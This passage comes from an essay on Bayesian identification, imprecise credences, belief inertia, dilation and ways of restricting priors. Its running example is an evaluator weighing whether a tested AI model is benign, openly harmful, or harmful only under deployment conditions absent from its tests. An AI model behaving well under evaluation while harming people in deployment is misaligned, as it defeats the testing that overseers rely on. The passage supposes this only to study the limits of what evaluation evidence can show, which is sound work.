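For a numerical quantity such as overall support, the members' posterior means form an interval whose ends are the posterior means of the two ends of the identified set. If the pollster starts with a flat prior over the three shares, this interval runs from 0.333 to 0.667 before the poll. After a poll of 100 voters with the shares above, it runs from 0.476 to 0.680. After 1,000 voters it runs from 0.480 to 0.680, and polling more will hardly change it.

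Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that this happens in general. As the data grow, the set of posterior means converges with probability 1 to the convex hull of the true identified set, which for a single number is the identified set with any gaps filled in. The main conditions are that the data eventually reveal φ, and that the identified set is bounded and changes continuously with φ. Evidence therefore narrows the range while φ is uncertain, and the narrowing stops at the width of the identified set.

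In the running example, Giacomini and Kitagawa's class would allow any division of credence between H and B. The credence in harm would then run from 0.5 to 1 before testing and from about 0.005 to 1 after fifty passes. The evaluator's range after fifty passes, about 0.10 to 0.40, is narrower only because they set limits on the within-class odds that did not come from the tests. The upper figure of 0.40 has no good basis unless those limits do.

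Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting the results from both approaches, though they don't claim that researchers ought to use many priors. They also offer a measure of how much a single prior contributes, which is 1 minus the ratio of its credible interval's width to the robust interval's width. The robust interval is the shortest interval to which every member gives at least the stated probability. For the pollster who ended up with 0.59 to 0.61, the robust interval with unlimited data is the whole identified set, so the measure is 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.9, meaning that the pollster's assumption about the refusers made the interval 90% narrower.

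Real studies can depend as heavily on the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of how output responds to monetary policy. Economists often identify such responses by assuming only their signs, for example that a certain shock does not raise prices. These sign restrictions had little identifying power by themselves, so the unrevisable prior largely determined the standard Bayesian results. All the 90 per cent robust intervals they reported contained zero.

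### Two causal models with the same data

Causal questions often raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, or a third factor, such as being bullied, might cause both, so the correlation alone does not settle what to believe.

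In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate from a table of data how much an outcome would change if someone intervened on each of the other variables. They trained it on artificial tables generated from causal models with known effects. The ideal output for such a network is the posterior mean of each effect. They proved that, as the data grow, this mean converges to the true effect if the effect is the same in all the observationally equivalent models. Otherwise, under a regularity condition, it converges to an average of the effects in those models, weighted by the prior alone.

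Their simplest case has two normally distributed variables, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.6. In one model X causes Y, so moving X from one standard deviation below its mean to one above it raises Y by 1.2 standard deviations. In the other model Y causes X, so moving X has no effect on Y. Both models predict the same data. If the prior weights them equally, the posterior mean of the effect settles at 0.6. Its squared error is 0.36 whichever model is true, and no method that uses only the observed data can guarantee a smaller one. An estimate of 1.2 would be right if X causes Y, but its squared error would be 1.44 if Y causes X.

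Someone with imprecise credences would do no better, though they would at least not mistake a stable estimate for an accurate one. If their credence that X causes Y ran from 0.2 to 0.5, their estimates of the effect would settle between 0.24 and 0.60.

The equivalence between the two models depends on the noise being normally distributed. In linear models with other kinds of noise and no hidden common causes, the direction of causation can be detected in the data. Flaxman and colleagues tested their network on linear models with five explanatory variables. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.98 when the noise was not normal, but at only 0.79 when it was. When the data cannot distinguish the models, the researchers see three options: add an assumption that separates them, observe what happens after an intervention, or decline to answer.

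### Learning about an unidentified quantity indirectly

Many Bayesian statisticians have not seen this as much of a problem. According to Florens and Simoni, Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes Bayesians no real difficulty, because a proper prior always leads to a well-defined posterior. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote two later statisticians who called identifiability, in some sense, "a non-issue for Bayesian analyses". San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, calls the matter "still debatable". But one can have a posterior without having learned anything, and Joseph Kadane pointed out in 1974 that identification depends on the likelihood function, which is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else.

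A better argument for Lindley's relaxed attitude is that data can change opinions about an unidentified quantity if the prior connects it to an identified one. Suppose the pollster is confident that support among refusers is within five percentage points of support among people who answer. Before the poll, she has no idea how popular the proposal is with either group. She then learns that 60 per cent of those who answered favour it, and concludes that between 55 and 65 per cent of refusers do too.

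This is consistent with the invariance proof. If the share of support among people who answer is held fixed, the hypothesis that 60 per cent of refusers favour the proposal makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that 20 per cent do. But given her assumption, the pollster expects a share near 60 per cent among people who answer if the first hypothesis is true, and near 20 per cent if the second is. Florens and Simoni make the general point that if the prior makes the identified and unidentified parameters dependent, averaging over the identified one leaves a likelihood that varies with the unidentified one.

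The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose testing has ruled out O, and the developer used either an old training recipe or a new one. Everyone on the committee thinks the model has a 0.4 probability of being H if it came from the new recipe and 0.1 if it came from the old one. But the members' credences that the developer used the new recipe range from 0.1 to 0.9, so their credences in H range from 0.13 to 0.37. The recipes produce different habits of phrasing, and the test transcripts are 1,000 times as probable under the new one. The credences in H then narrow to between 0.397 and 0.400.

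The transcripts resolved this disagreement because it was about the recipe. If the members had known the recipe and disagreed about how often it produces H, the same transcripts would not have resolved their disagreement. Indirect learning therefore helps only if the members disagree about some fact that the data can reveal and agree about how that fact bears on H.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes the limit as the lack of a "Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior makes the analysis possible, but some quantities will have the same posterior as prior. In the running example, one such quantity is the probability of H given that the model is not openly harmful. In the poll, it is the gap between support among refusers and support among people who answer, if the pollster's opinion about the gap doesn't depend on how popular the proposal is. Even polling a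 million people wouldn't test her assumption that the gap is small.

Florens and Simoni find cases where a prior makes an unidentified parameter fully identified. In ordinary models with a fixed number of parameters, this requires a prior that fixes the answer in advance, which they regard as wholly artificial. Full identification can arise more naturally when the unknown is a function drawn from a random process. If the data reveal the function, they may also reveal the settings of the process that produced it.

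Indirect learning also makes a posterior easy to misread. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, warn that a difference between the prior and the posterior does not show that the data identify a parameter. It is more informative to check whether the posterior remains sensitive to the prior. Each member's credence in H almost doubles over fifty passes, entirely because O declines. The increase looks like substantial learning about H, but the highest credence is four times the lowest both before and after.

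### Whether observational equivalence lasts

Another reply is that the hypotheses may not be equivalent. In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, Worrall (2009) distinguishes theories that fit the same data so far from theories that share all their observational consequences. One can always construct a rival that fits the data so far, but he sees no reason to think that the evidence supports it equally well. H and B fall between his two categories, because they make the same predictions about every possible test result but not about deployment.

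The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that all claims of empirical equivalence are provisional. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh 2022) sets out their argument in three steps. What scientists can observe depends on their current knowledge and technology. A theory usually predicts observations only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, such as how an instrument works. Scientists also revise those assumptions and add new ones. Two theories that now share all their observable consequences may therefore have different ones later.

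Laudan and Leplin also denied that theories with the same consequences must have the same support. The theory of continental drift implies that every region once had a different climate and that the magnetism of old rocks is out of line with the Earth's present magnetic poles. Magnetic measurements that confirm the second claim support the theory, and through it the first claim, even though a different climate in the past does not imply anything about magnetism. This is the philosophical counterpart of indirect learning, because a general theory connects the two claims just as the pollster's assumption connects people who answer with people who refuse.

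Conversely, evidence can fit a hypothesis without supporting it. Laudan and Leplin imagine someone who believes that regular reading of scripture brings on puberty in boys. A researcher makes 1,000 boys read scripture from the age of seven, and nine years later all of them have reached puberty. The hypothesis predicted this result, but the boys would have reached puberty without reading scripture. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it is when a model passes a test that both H and B predict it will pass.

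Some philosophers deny that two theories with the same predictions are rivals. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) explain in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* that this response treats the two as different formulations of a single theory. It is always a reasonable first response according to an argument adapted from the philosopher John Norton, but never according to one from Laudan and Leplin. Either way, the evaluator cannot use it, because B and H differ over whether people will be harmed.

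Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept most of Laudan and Leplin's argument but deny that it solves the problem of underdetermination. An equivalence that could break down may never do so. In Lorentz's ether theory, moving rods shrink and moving clocks slow down by exactly the amounts that special relativity predicts, so better rods and clocks won't separate the two theories. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) adds cases from physics in which rival theories are clearly distinct but make such similar predictions that there is no realistic prospect of telling them apart.

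Leplin relied on the possibility of confirming auxiliary assumptions independently, but *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* (2000) objects that he inconsistently admits only those that fit theories already confirmed.

The evaluator can still use the idea that predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions. The hypothesis that a model is harmful does not by itself predict a clean test record. H includes the further assumption that something present in deployment but missing from the tests triggers the harm. Evidence about this assumption can come from outside the test results, for example from studying what the model responds to. If it showed that this model was unlikely to react to any such difference, that would be a reason to lower every member's odds of H against B. Until such evidence arrives, the odds stay between 1:9 and 2:3, even if everyone expects better instruments to change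 them eventually.

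## Why very wide priors may not narrow even when predictions differ

In the running example, testing cannot separate H from B, but fifty passes lower every member's credence in O from 0.5 to about 0.005.

Suppose instead that the evaluator had no idea how probable O was, so that the credal set included every credence in O strictly between 0 and 1. This is a vacuous prior for O. After the same fifty passes, a member that started at 0.99 has fallen to 0.34, but one that started at 0.9999 is still at 0.98. Another fifty passes bring that second member down to 0.21, but others that started even closer to 1 are then still at 0.98. The range for O therefore runs from 0 to 1 however many tests the model passes.

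This is belief inertia, but its cause differs from the one in the last section. There, the two hypotheses made equal predictions, so no member's odds between them moved. Here every member's odds move by the same large factor, and if the model keeps passing, each member's credence that the model is openly harmful will eventually fall close to zero. But the set has no highest prior credence in open harm, so after any number of passes, some members' credences are still high. A new kind of test would not help, because the inertia comes from the evaluator's prior.

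Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives a starker example. An urn contains either only green marbles or exactly one green marble in ten, and someone has no idea which, so the members of their credal set assign every credence from 0 to 1 to the hypothesis that all the marbles are green. One green draw changes a member's credence from x to x/(0.1 + 0.9x). This expression rises continuously from 0 to 1 as x does, so every credence in that range is still held by some member after the draw. Each member's credence rises unless it was already 0 or 1, but the set as a whole does not narrow. The same is true after four billion green draws, although Rinard says that anyone should by then be more confident than not that all the marbles are green.

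### Joyce's coin of unknown bias

Joyce's example is a coin about which someone knows nothing. Each member of the credal set has a probability density over the coin's possible chances of heads, and its probability of heads on the next flip is the average of those chances, weighted by the density. Joyce thinks the person has no grounds for excluding any density, so these probabilities range from 0 to 1.

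After the coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, some members of Joyce's set still make heads on the next flip almost certain, even though the flips look like excellent evidence that the coin is close to fair. This happens because the set includes all the Beta priors. Each Beta prior eventually moves toward the observed frequency. Beta(49099, 1), for example, gives heads a probability of 0.99 after these flips but only 0.52 after a million flips, half of them heads. After those million flips, however, Beta(49000099, 1) still gives heads a probability of 0.99.

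Joyce accepts this result. In a passage Vallinder quotes, he writes that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about how the data should change one's opinions, and a person who knows nothing about the coin has no such view.

I think "no view" is too strong.

Observing heads raises the forecast of heads under every prior that leaves the coin's chance uncertain. But there is no minimum amount by which the forecast must rise, and without one the range of forecasts cannot narrow.

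Joyce mentions that people who don't share his view that the evidence alone should determine the credal set might avoid this problem by restricting the set. They could exclude densities that give zero probability to some interval of chances, since updating could never raise that probability above zero. They could also require every density in the set to give heads on the first flip a probability between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

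Vallinder proves that this would not work. For any number of flips, any number of heads among them, and any value between the two limits, some density satisfies both of Joyce's restrictions and still forecasts exactly that value after the flips. For example, Beta(1600,400) gives some probability to every interval of chances and has a mean of 0.8. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, its forecast is (1600 + 500)/(2000 + 1000), or 0.7. The density carries as much weight as 2,000 flips already observed, so 1,000 real ones cannot outweigh it, and its forecast needs 58,000 evenly split flips to come within 0.01 of one half. Members closer to the upper limit can respond even less to evidence. Beta(69810,8190) has a mean of 0.895 and forecasts 0.89 after the same 1,000 flips.

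The restrictions therefore rule out the most extreme starting opinions, but the inertia remains because they don't limit how firmly a member holds its opinion. After any number of flips, the range still includes everything between 0.1 and 0.9, and it can be wider because some members move outside those limits as they learn.

Vallinder also suggests admitting only Beta(a, b) priors in which neither parameter is more than some fixed multiple of the other, which he thinks would allow learning. As stated, this restriction fails for the same reason. If the multiple is 4, it admits both Beta(1600, 400) and Beta(1600000, 400000), and the second still gives a forecast of almost 0.8 after the 1,000 flips. Bounding the ratio of a to b limits only the prior's mean, so a bound on a + b is needed to limit how strongly the prior resists evidence.

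Vallinder thinks that inertia is a worse problem for Joyce than for a precise Bayesian with similar views about evidence, though he accepts that it is not an objection to imprecise credences as such. A precise Bayesian can also have a prior that changes slowly with evidence, so the problem might lie in the priors rather than in the use of a set. But Joyce requires everyone who knows nothing about the coin to include Beta(1600,400) in their set, while a precise Bayesian is only allowed to start with it. And a precise Bayesian who starts with it will eventually get close to the truth, while the imprecise range never narrows.

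### From one coin to almost every proposition

One could accept inertia for a mysterious coin and hope that such cases are rare. Vallinder argues that on Joyce's view they are everywhere. He calls the problem with the coin local belief inertia, and his argument for global belief inertia has five premises:

1. A rational person's credal set contains all the credence functions compatible with their evidence, and no others.
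2. Compatibility is an objective matter, so there is exactly one correct credal set for someone with no evidence at all.
3. Without evidence, the only legitimate constraints concern how to respond to things one might learn, except perhaps for a ban on credences of exactly 0 or 1. For example, someone who learns only that the chance of rain is 0.3 should have a credence of 0.3 in rain.
4. These constraints leave the starting credence in every contingent proposition (one that could be true or false) completely open, so it ranges from 0 to 1.
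5. In practice, almost nothing short of proof can narrow a range that starts this wide.

A person's credence in any proposition therefore runs from 0 to 1 unless their evidence logically entails that it is true or that it is false.

The fourth premise follows from the third because a credence in rain is an average of the possible chances of rain, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. The constraint fixes the credence in rain given each chance, but it doesn't restrict the weights, so the average can take any value.

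To support the fifth premise, Vallinder considers how someone might narrow such a range. Learning the chance of an event would narrow it, but people usually estimate chances from observed frequencies, and these don't help someone with this prior, as in the coin example. The person might infer from a coin's physical symmetry that its chance of landing heads is 0.5, but only if they already know that its size and the time of day make no difference. That knowledge comes from physical theories, and the person's credence in those theories is vacuous too. Deferring to an expert has similar problems. The person shouldn't defer to a credence that is more precise than the evidence allows, and their credence that someone is an expert is vacuous anyway.

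Vallinder holds that an argument can start from a state of no evidence even though nobody has ever been in one. On this view, a prior credal set represents a person's standards for assessing evidence, whether or not they ever held it as an opinion. Joyce also needs to make claims about those standards. When he says that a precise credence about the urn of unknown colours is irrational, he rules out any prior that would give a precise answer once the person learned about the urn.

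The result would rule out almost all ordinary reasoning. People could still think four heads in a row more likely than five, because this holds on every probability function. But they could not think the sun more likely than not to rise tomorrow unless their evidence proved it would.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. In Vallinder's curry example, 0.9 seems too high a credence that his friend will have phaal tonight, although no known chance rules it out. Perhaps some priors are unreasonable, and no fact about chances is needed to explain why. Vallinder replies that Joyce cannot comfortably say this, because Joyce rejected the principle of indifference for going beyond the evidence. This is a strong reply to Joyce, but it does not affect people with other reasons for using a range. An evaluator can hold a credence from 0.05 to 0.20 in H without inertia if they admit that the limits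 rest partly on judgement.

Accepting inertia may have another drawback. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that it could make a person's beliefs depend on whether they became aware of a possibility before or after they got the evidence. The order in which two pieces of evidence arrive, by contrast, makes no difference under memberwise conditioning.

Suppose that before anyone draws a marble from Rinard's urn, Anna considers the hypothesis that all the marbles are green and gives it a vacuous prior. After a hundred green draws, her range is still 0 to 1. Ben sees the same draws and only then thinks of the hypothesis. If he forms his first opinion of it in light of the draws, he may well settle on a range close to 1. His credence would then be very different from Anna's, even though they have the same evidence and are considering the same hypotheses.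 A defender of vacuous priors could tell Ben to work out what he would have thought before the draws and update from there. He would then agree with Anna, but only because he too would have learned nothing about the hypothesis from the draws.

### Whether ignorance requires a vacuous prior

Rinard has an argument against vacuous priors that does not depend on learning. Suppose Candace is about to draw a marble from each of two urns, GREEN and MYSTERY. She is certain that GREEN contains only green marbles, and she knows nothing about the colours in MYSTERY. She should clearly be more confident of drawing a green marble from GREEN than from MYSTERY.

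On the committee view, an agent is more confident of drawing a green marble from GREEN than from MYSTERY only if every committee member is. If her credence in drawing green from MYSTERY runs from 0 to 1 inclusive, some member gives it probability 1, the same as for GREEN. So for her to be more confident of drawing green from GREEN, the range cannot include 1.

Leaving out the endpoints doesn't solve the problem. Rinard adds an urn of a million marbles, all green except one, which is white. Candace's credence in drawing green from it should be 0.999999, and she should be far less confident of drawing green from MYSTERY. But a range that includes everything strictly between 0 and 1 has members above 0.999999, so the range for MYSTERY must stop below that number.

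Rinard acknowledges that the argument relies on requiring unanimity. Someone could defend vacuous priors by proposing a different rule, though she doubts a satisfactory one exists.

Rinard also considers two reasons why vacuous priors seemed attractive. The first is that without evidence there can be no constraints. She answers that a lack of evidence calls for being uncertain, and being uncertain about MYSTERY already excludes credences very close to 0 or 1. The second is that, for all Candace knows, the chance of green could be any number, so excluding a credence might seem to exclude a chance. But a member of the set with a credence of 0.5 in green can still give some probability to every possible chance, including 1, so rejecting a credence of 1 doesn't rule out an all-green urn.

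Slightly restricting the prior credences can make a large difference. If the credences that Rinard's other urn is all green initially ran from 0.00001 to 0.99999, ten green draws would raise the lowest to about 0.99999. The restriction works because there are only two hypotheses, so limiting the credence in one also limits the prior odds between them. The coin has infinitely many possible chances, and Vallinder's theorem shows that limiting the forecasts is not enough in that case.

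Rinard thinks that every exact cut-off is arbitrary, much like an exact boundary between red and orange, so she does not recommend those endpoints, or any others, as a complete description of Candace's opinion. On her proposal, an interval only marks which credences are definitely not Candace's, and leaves open whether every number inside it is a live option.

### Near-ignorance and the imprecise Dirichlet model

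The statistician Peter Walley looked for a prior that would be vacuous about the next observation but still allow learning. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) reports his proof that completely vacuous opinions stay vacuous whatever the data. He also thought ignorance should satisfy two principles. The symmetry principle forbids favouring one outcome over another. Under the embedding principle, the probability of an outcome should not depend on how one lists the alternatives, so the probability of drawing a black marble should be the same whether the other possibility is "not black" or ten separate colours. Walley proved that only a vacuous range of probabilities for each outcome satisfies both principles.

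His solution was near-ignorance, which means being vacuous about some quantities but not about all of them. The best-known version is the imprecise Dirichlet model. For a coin, it consists of the priors Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where s is a fixed positive number and t takes every value strictly between 0 and 1. A member's forecast before any flips is t, so the forecasts run from 0 to 1. After y heads in n flips, the forecast is

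(st + y)/(s + n)

The lowest forecasts approach y/(n + s) and the highest approach (y + s)/(n + s), so the range has width s/(n + s). With s = 2, the width is about 0.002 after 1,000 flips.

| Flips, half of them heads | Forecasts with no prior excluded | Forecasts in the imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.417 to 0.583 |
| 100 | 0 to 1 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
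| 1,000 | 0 to 1 | 0.499 to 0.501 |

The model works because s, the sum of the two Beta parameters, measures how many imaginary flips a prior counts as. When s is 2, every member's prior counts as two flips, so the model excludes Beta(1600,400), which counts as 2,000. The same formula applies to marbles of many colours, with Dirichlet distributions replacing Beta ones. If 500 of 1,000 draws are black, the probability that the next draw is black ranges from 0.499 to 0.501, however one classifies the other colours.

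The model does not start from complete ignorance, though. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007) explain in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that a person who uses it knows nothing about the next outcome but does have opinions about the underlying chances. Those opinions can be strong. With s = 2, every member gives a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two flips matching. Someone who claims to know nothing about the coin might not want to bet on that. A larger s lowers that minimum but also slows learning.

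### When the measurements contain errors

The imprecise Dirichlet model assumes that people observe outcomes directly. Often they see only indirect evidence, as when a doctor learns a test result but not whether the patient is ill. The outcome of interest, here the illness, is then a latent variable. Piatti and colleagues prove that near-ignorance can block learning in such cases, even if the measurement is almost perfect and its error rate is known exactly.

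Piatti and colleagues' main example is a medical test that gives false positives and false negatives at known rates. Researchers test a random sample of people to learn what proportion of the population is ill, then use the results to predict whether the next person is ill. They start with a near-ignorance prior, under which the probability that the next person is ill ranges from 0 to 1. Piatti and colleagues show that it still ranges from 0 to 1 after any number of tests.

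The prior includes some probability functions on which it is almost certain that nobody is ill, and others on which it is almost certain that everyone is. With a perfect test, a single positive result would rule out the hypothesis that nobody is ill, so every function would then give it probability zero. With an imperfect test, the result could be an error, so the hypothesis keeps some probability. For any finite number of results, the prior includes a function extreme enough that it remains almost certain that nobody is ill.

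Suppose the test is wrong 1 per cent of the time, for ill and healthy people alike, and 50 of 100 people test positive. Consider only two hypotheses: nobody in the population is ill, or half of it is. The results are about 1.3 × 10⁷⁰ times as probable if half the population is ill than if nobody is. But a member who began with odds of 10⁸⁰ to 1 that nobody is ill would still have odds of nearly eight billion to one, and would conclude that all fifty positive results were mistakes.

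These members remain in the set even when s is fixed. Fixing s limits how much a prior weighs relative to direct observations, but t can still be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, which puts nearly all the probability on chances close to 0 or 1. In the example, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would give a range from 0.490 to 0.510 if the test were perfect, but with a 1 per cent error rate the range is 0 to 1. A single uniform prior would give 0.5 in both cases. Statisticians who use one prior can usually ignore a tiny measurement error, but Piatti and colleagues show that this is not safe with a near-ignorance set.

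More generally, they prove that a vacuous range stays vacuous if the observed data have a positive probability under every possible set of chances and this probability varies continuously with the chances. For the imprecise Dirichlet model, they also give the exact conditions for learning. The highest probability that the next person is ill falls below 1 only if the researchers have seen a result that an ill person could not produce, and the lowest probability rises above 0 only if they have seen a result that only an ill person could produce. If a test had false negatives but no false positives, one positive result would therefore raise the lower end of the range, but no result would bring down the upper end.

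Predicting only the next test result, rather than illness, doesn't help if the researchers take the error rate into account. The chance of a positive result must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, because even a population with nobody ill yields some false positives, and the forecasts continue to cover that whole interval. Applying the model to the test results as if every chance from 0 to 1 were possible, and correcting for errors afterwards, can produce an impossible probability. If all 100 people tested negative, the lowest forecast of a positive result would approach 0, and the correction would turn it into a probability of about −0.01 that the next person is ill.

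People who use the imprecise Dirichlet model generally treat their observations as perfect, and Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that this has produced useful results. They describe the conflict between their theorem and this success as an unsolved problem. One plausible explanation is that users never seriously consider the extreme priors, and get sensible answers because the mathematical shortcut excludes them. Preliminary experiments by Piatti and colleagues are consistent with this, since learning became possible once they removed priors that were too close to certainty. However, it is difficult to justify any particular cutoff for removing them.

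### Dilation and distention

Inertia prevents a range from narrowing, whereas dilation widens the range for a proposition whichever result an experiment produces. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) describes the standard example of dilation, which needs only a fair coin and a proposition G of very uncertain probability. Let G be the claim that a certain distant planet has liquid water. One member of the credal set gives G a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, but both agree that the coin is fair and has no connection with the planet.

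The coin and the planet "match" if the coin lands heads and the planet has water, or if the coin lands tails and the planet has none. Before the flip, both members assign a match exactly 0.5, because the coin has an even chance of matching whether or not the planet has water. If the coin lands heads, a match requires water, so the members now assign it 0.1 and 0.9. If the coin lands tails, a match requires no water, so they assign it 0.9 and 0.1. Either way, the person's precise credence of 0.5 becomes a range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the person knew beforehand that it would.

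Dilation can make free information look harmful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a precise Bayesian who maximizes expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. But suppose someone with the imprecise credences above values every bet at the lowest value any member of their credal set gives it, and can buy a ticket for 40 pence that pays £1 if the coin and planet match. Before the flip, both members value the ticket at 50 pence, 10 pence more than its price, so the person would buy it. After the flip, one member values it at only 10 pence, so the person would refuse it. They would therefore pay up to 10 pence to decide without seeing the coin.

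Some philosophers regard this as a reason to reject imprecise credences altogether. But the members disagreed about the planet before the coin was flipped. Their disagreement cancelled out in their initial credences for the claim, and after the flip it no longer does. The initial credence of 0.5 hid this disagreement, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, in discussing dilation, that the range for a single proposition leaves out information about a person's beliefs.

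Stewart and Nielsen measure disagreement by total variation distance, the measure used in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. In the coin example, the two members' largest disagreement about any event is 0.8 before the flip and remains 0.8 whichever way the coin lands. Stewart and Nielsen call it distention when this distance increases whatever the result.

Stewart and Nielsen's example of distention can be put in terms of a tournament with four teams. One forecaster gives the teams chances of 10, 20, 10 and 60 per cent of winning, and another gives them 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent. Their largest disagreement about any event is 0.1. It rises to about 0.167 if they learn that one of the first two teams won, and to about 0.107 if they learn that one of the last two won. Yet no experiment on these four outcomes would dilate the range for any event. Neither dilation nor distention therefore requires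 the other, though Stewart and Nielsen also give a case in which both happen at once.

Several statisticians have presented dilation as the opposite of merging, in which evidence brings opinions together. Stewart and Nielsen object that merging concerns the overall distance between opinions, which dilation need not increase, and that distention, which does increase it, is the better opposite. Neither dilation nor distention shows that disagreement will last. A credal set with finitely many corners, whose members agree about which events are impossible, can dilate or distend after one experiment and still merge as evidence accumulates. The vacuous sets in Joyce's and Rinard's examples never merge, because at every stage some members remain close to each extreme.

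## Proposals to restrict the priors or change the updating rule

Some proposals to avoid belief inertia keep memberwise conditioning but exclude the priors that cause it. Others change how the set is updated. These proposals mostly address cases like the coin of unknown bias, where the hypotheses make different predictions. A proposal can therefore prevent inertia in those cases without helping an evaluator decide between H and B.

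### Limiting how stubborn a prior may be

*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) proposes avoiding inertia in the coin example by excluding priors that respond very slowly to evidence, such as Beta(1600,400). Bradley describes each Beta prior by its forecast for the first flip, γ, and the number of imaginary flips it counts as, λ. He lets γ take any value between 0 and 1, because new flips soon correct an extreme first forecast if λ is small. But he caps λ at a maximum, λ_max. The forecasts then have the same upper and lower bounds as in the imprecise Dirichlet model, with λ_max in place of s, so they converge on the observed frequency.

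The maximum is harder to choose. The philosophers Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argued that anyone who objects to arbitrary credences must admit every prior that the evidence and the principles of rationality allow, which would mean including the stubborn ones again. Bradley replies that a further principle could exclude them by requiring the lowest forecast after specified evidence to be at least some positive number. For example, someone might insist on a credence of at least 0.4 in heads after 500 heads in 1,000 flips. This makes λ_max 250, since the lowest forecast is then 500/(1,000 + 250), or 0.4. The forecasts run from 0.4 to 0.6 after those flips, and from about 0.488 to 0.512 after 10,000 flips with half of them heads. Bradley thinks the choice of minimum reflects a person's attitude to epistemic risk. A cautious person sets a high λ_max and learns slowly, and Bradley doubts that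 rationality requires everyone to be equally cautious.

Bradley also argues that the resulting set, unlike any single prior, can represent ignorance in the same way however the possibilities are described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two metres. Indifference about the side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is at most one metre. Indifference about the area of a face, which can be up to four square metres, gives a probability of only 1/4 that the area is at most one square metre, even though the two conditions are equivalent. A set of priors with a limit on λ can start with the range from 0 to 1 under both descriptions and still learn from the cubes the factory makes.

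This prevents inertia when people observe outcomes directly. It does not prevent the inertia that comes from imperfect measurements, which can stop the imprecise Dirichlet model from learning even when s is fixed. It also does not help with H and B. A high λ makes a prior resist evidence that favors one hypothesis over another, but a passed test favors neither H nor B, so even the prior with the lowest λ keeps its old odds between them.

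### Constraints on the set as a whole

Bradley's limit applies to each prior separately. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2021) observes that philosophers usually turn norms for precise credences into constraints like this one, on individual members of the set. She argues that constraints on imprecise credences needn't take that form. According to Bradley, Moss holds that rational people should respond to evidence in a way that rules out inertia, and that this requirement applies to the whole set.

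Suppose a rule requires the forecasts from a set of priors to lie within 0.1 of each other after 1,000 flips. A set containing only Beta(1600,400) or only Beta(1,1) satisfies the rule. A set containing both breaks it, because after 500 heads their forecasts are 0.7 and 0.5. No list of acceptable priors could express this rule, since each of the two is acceptable without the other.

Bradley replies that for Beta priors, Moss's requirement amounts to a maximum for λ, which does constrain each member of the set. He also argues that evidence can narrow some maximally imprecise credences, such as those in the imprecise Dirichlet model. In his view, only a vacuous prior, which includes every probability function, cannot be narrowed, and he thinks this is the right result for someone who knows nothing about how the possibilities are related.

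As long as members of the set update by Bayes' rule, fifty passes leave each member's odds between H and B unchanged. Only a set whose members already agreed on those odds could satisfy a global constraint requiring the passes to narrow their range. The evaluator would therefore have to choose a single value for the odds before seeing any tests, and the tests would contribute nothing to the choice.

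### Discarding members that predicted badly

Another approach allows any prior into the set, then removes those that predict the evidence poorly. In the simplest version, which Vallinder discusses, a member stays only if it gave the evidence a probability above some threshold t. The remaining members then update by Bayes' rule.

This can remove inertia. Suppose the evaluator starts with a vacuous prior for O, and t is 0.5. A member that gives O a credence of x gives fifty passes a probability of about 1 − 0.995x, so every member with x above about 0.503 drops out. Among the rest, the highest credence in O after the passes is about 0.005.

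Vallinder points out two drawbacks. The order of the evidence can affect the result, and the set can end up empty. The original running example, in which every member assigns O a credence of 0.5, shows how easily the second can happen. Suppose t is 0.9. If the evaluator reads the results one at a time, no members are discarded, because each assigns the first pass a probability of 0.95 and each later pass a higher one. But reading all fifty at once eliminates every member, because each assigned the complete record a probability of about 0.503.

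Even when the evaluator learns the results one at a time, their order can affect which members remain in the set. Suppose a member assigns a 0.45 probability to a model passing a hard test, 0.6 to it passing an easy one, and 0.36 to it passing both. If t is 0.5 and the evaluator first learns that the model passed the hard test, the member is removed because 0.45 is below t. If the evaluator first learns that the model passed the easy test, the member stays. Its probability for the hard test then rises to 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, so it also stays after the hard result.

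A fixed threshold also fails for long records, because no Beta prior gives a particular sequence of 500 heads and 500 tails a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Comparing members with one another avoids this problem. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability. With a vacuous prior for O, this rule eliminates far too much. If the set includes a credence of 0 in O, a single pass removes every other credence, and the evaluator becomes certain that the model isn't openly harmful, even though nine in ten openly harmful models would have passed. If the next result is a failure, all the remaining members gave it a probability of 0. If the set excludes a credence of exactly 0, no member gave the pass the highest probability, so the rule gives no answer.

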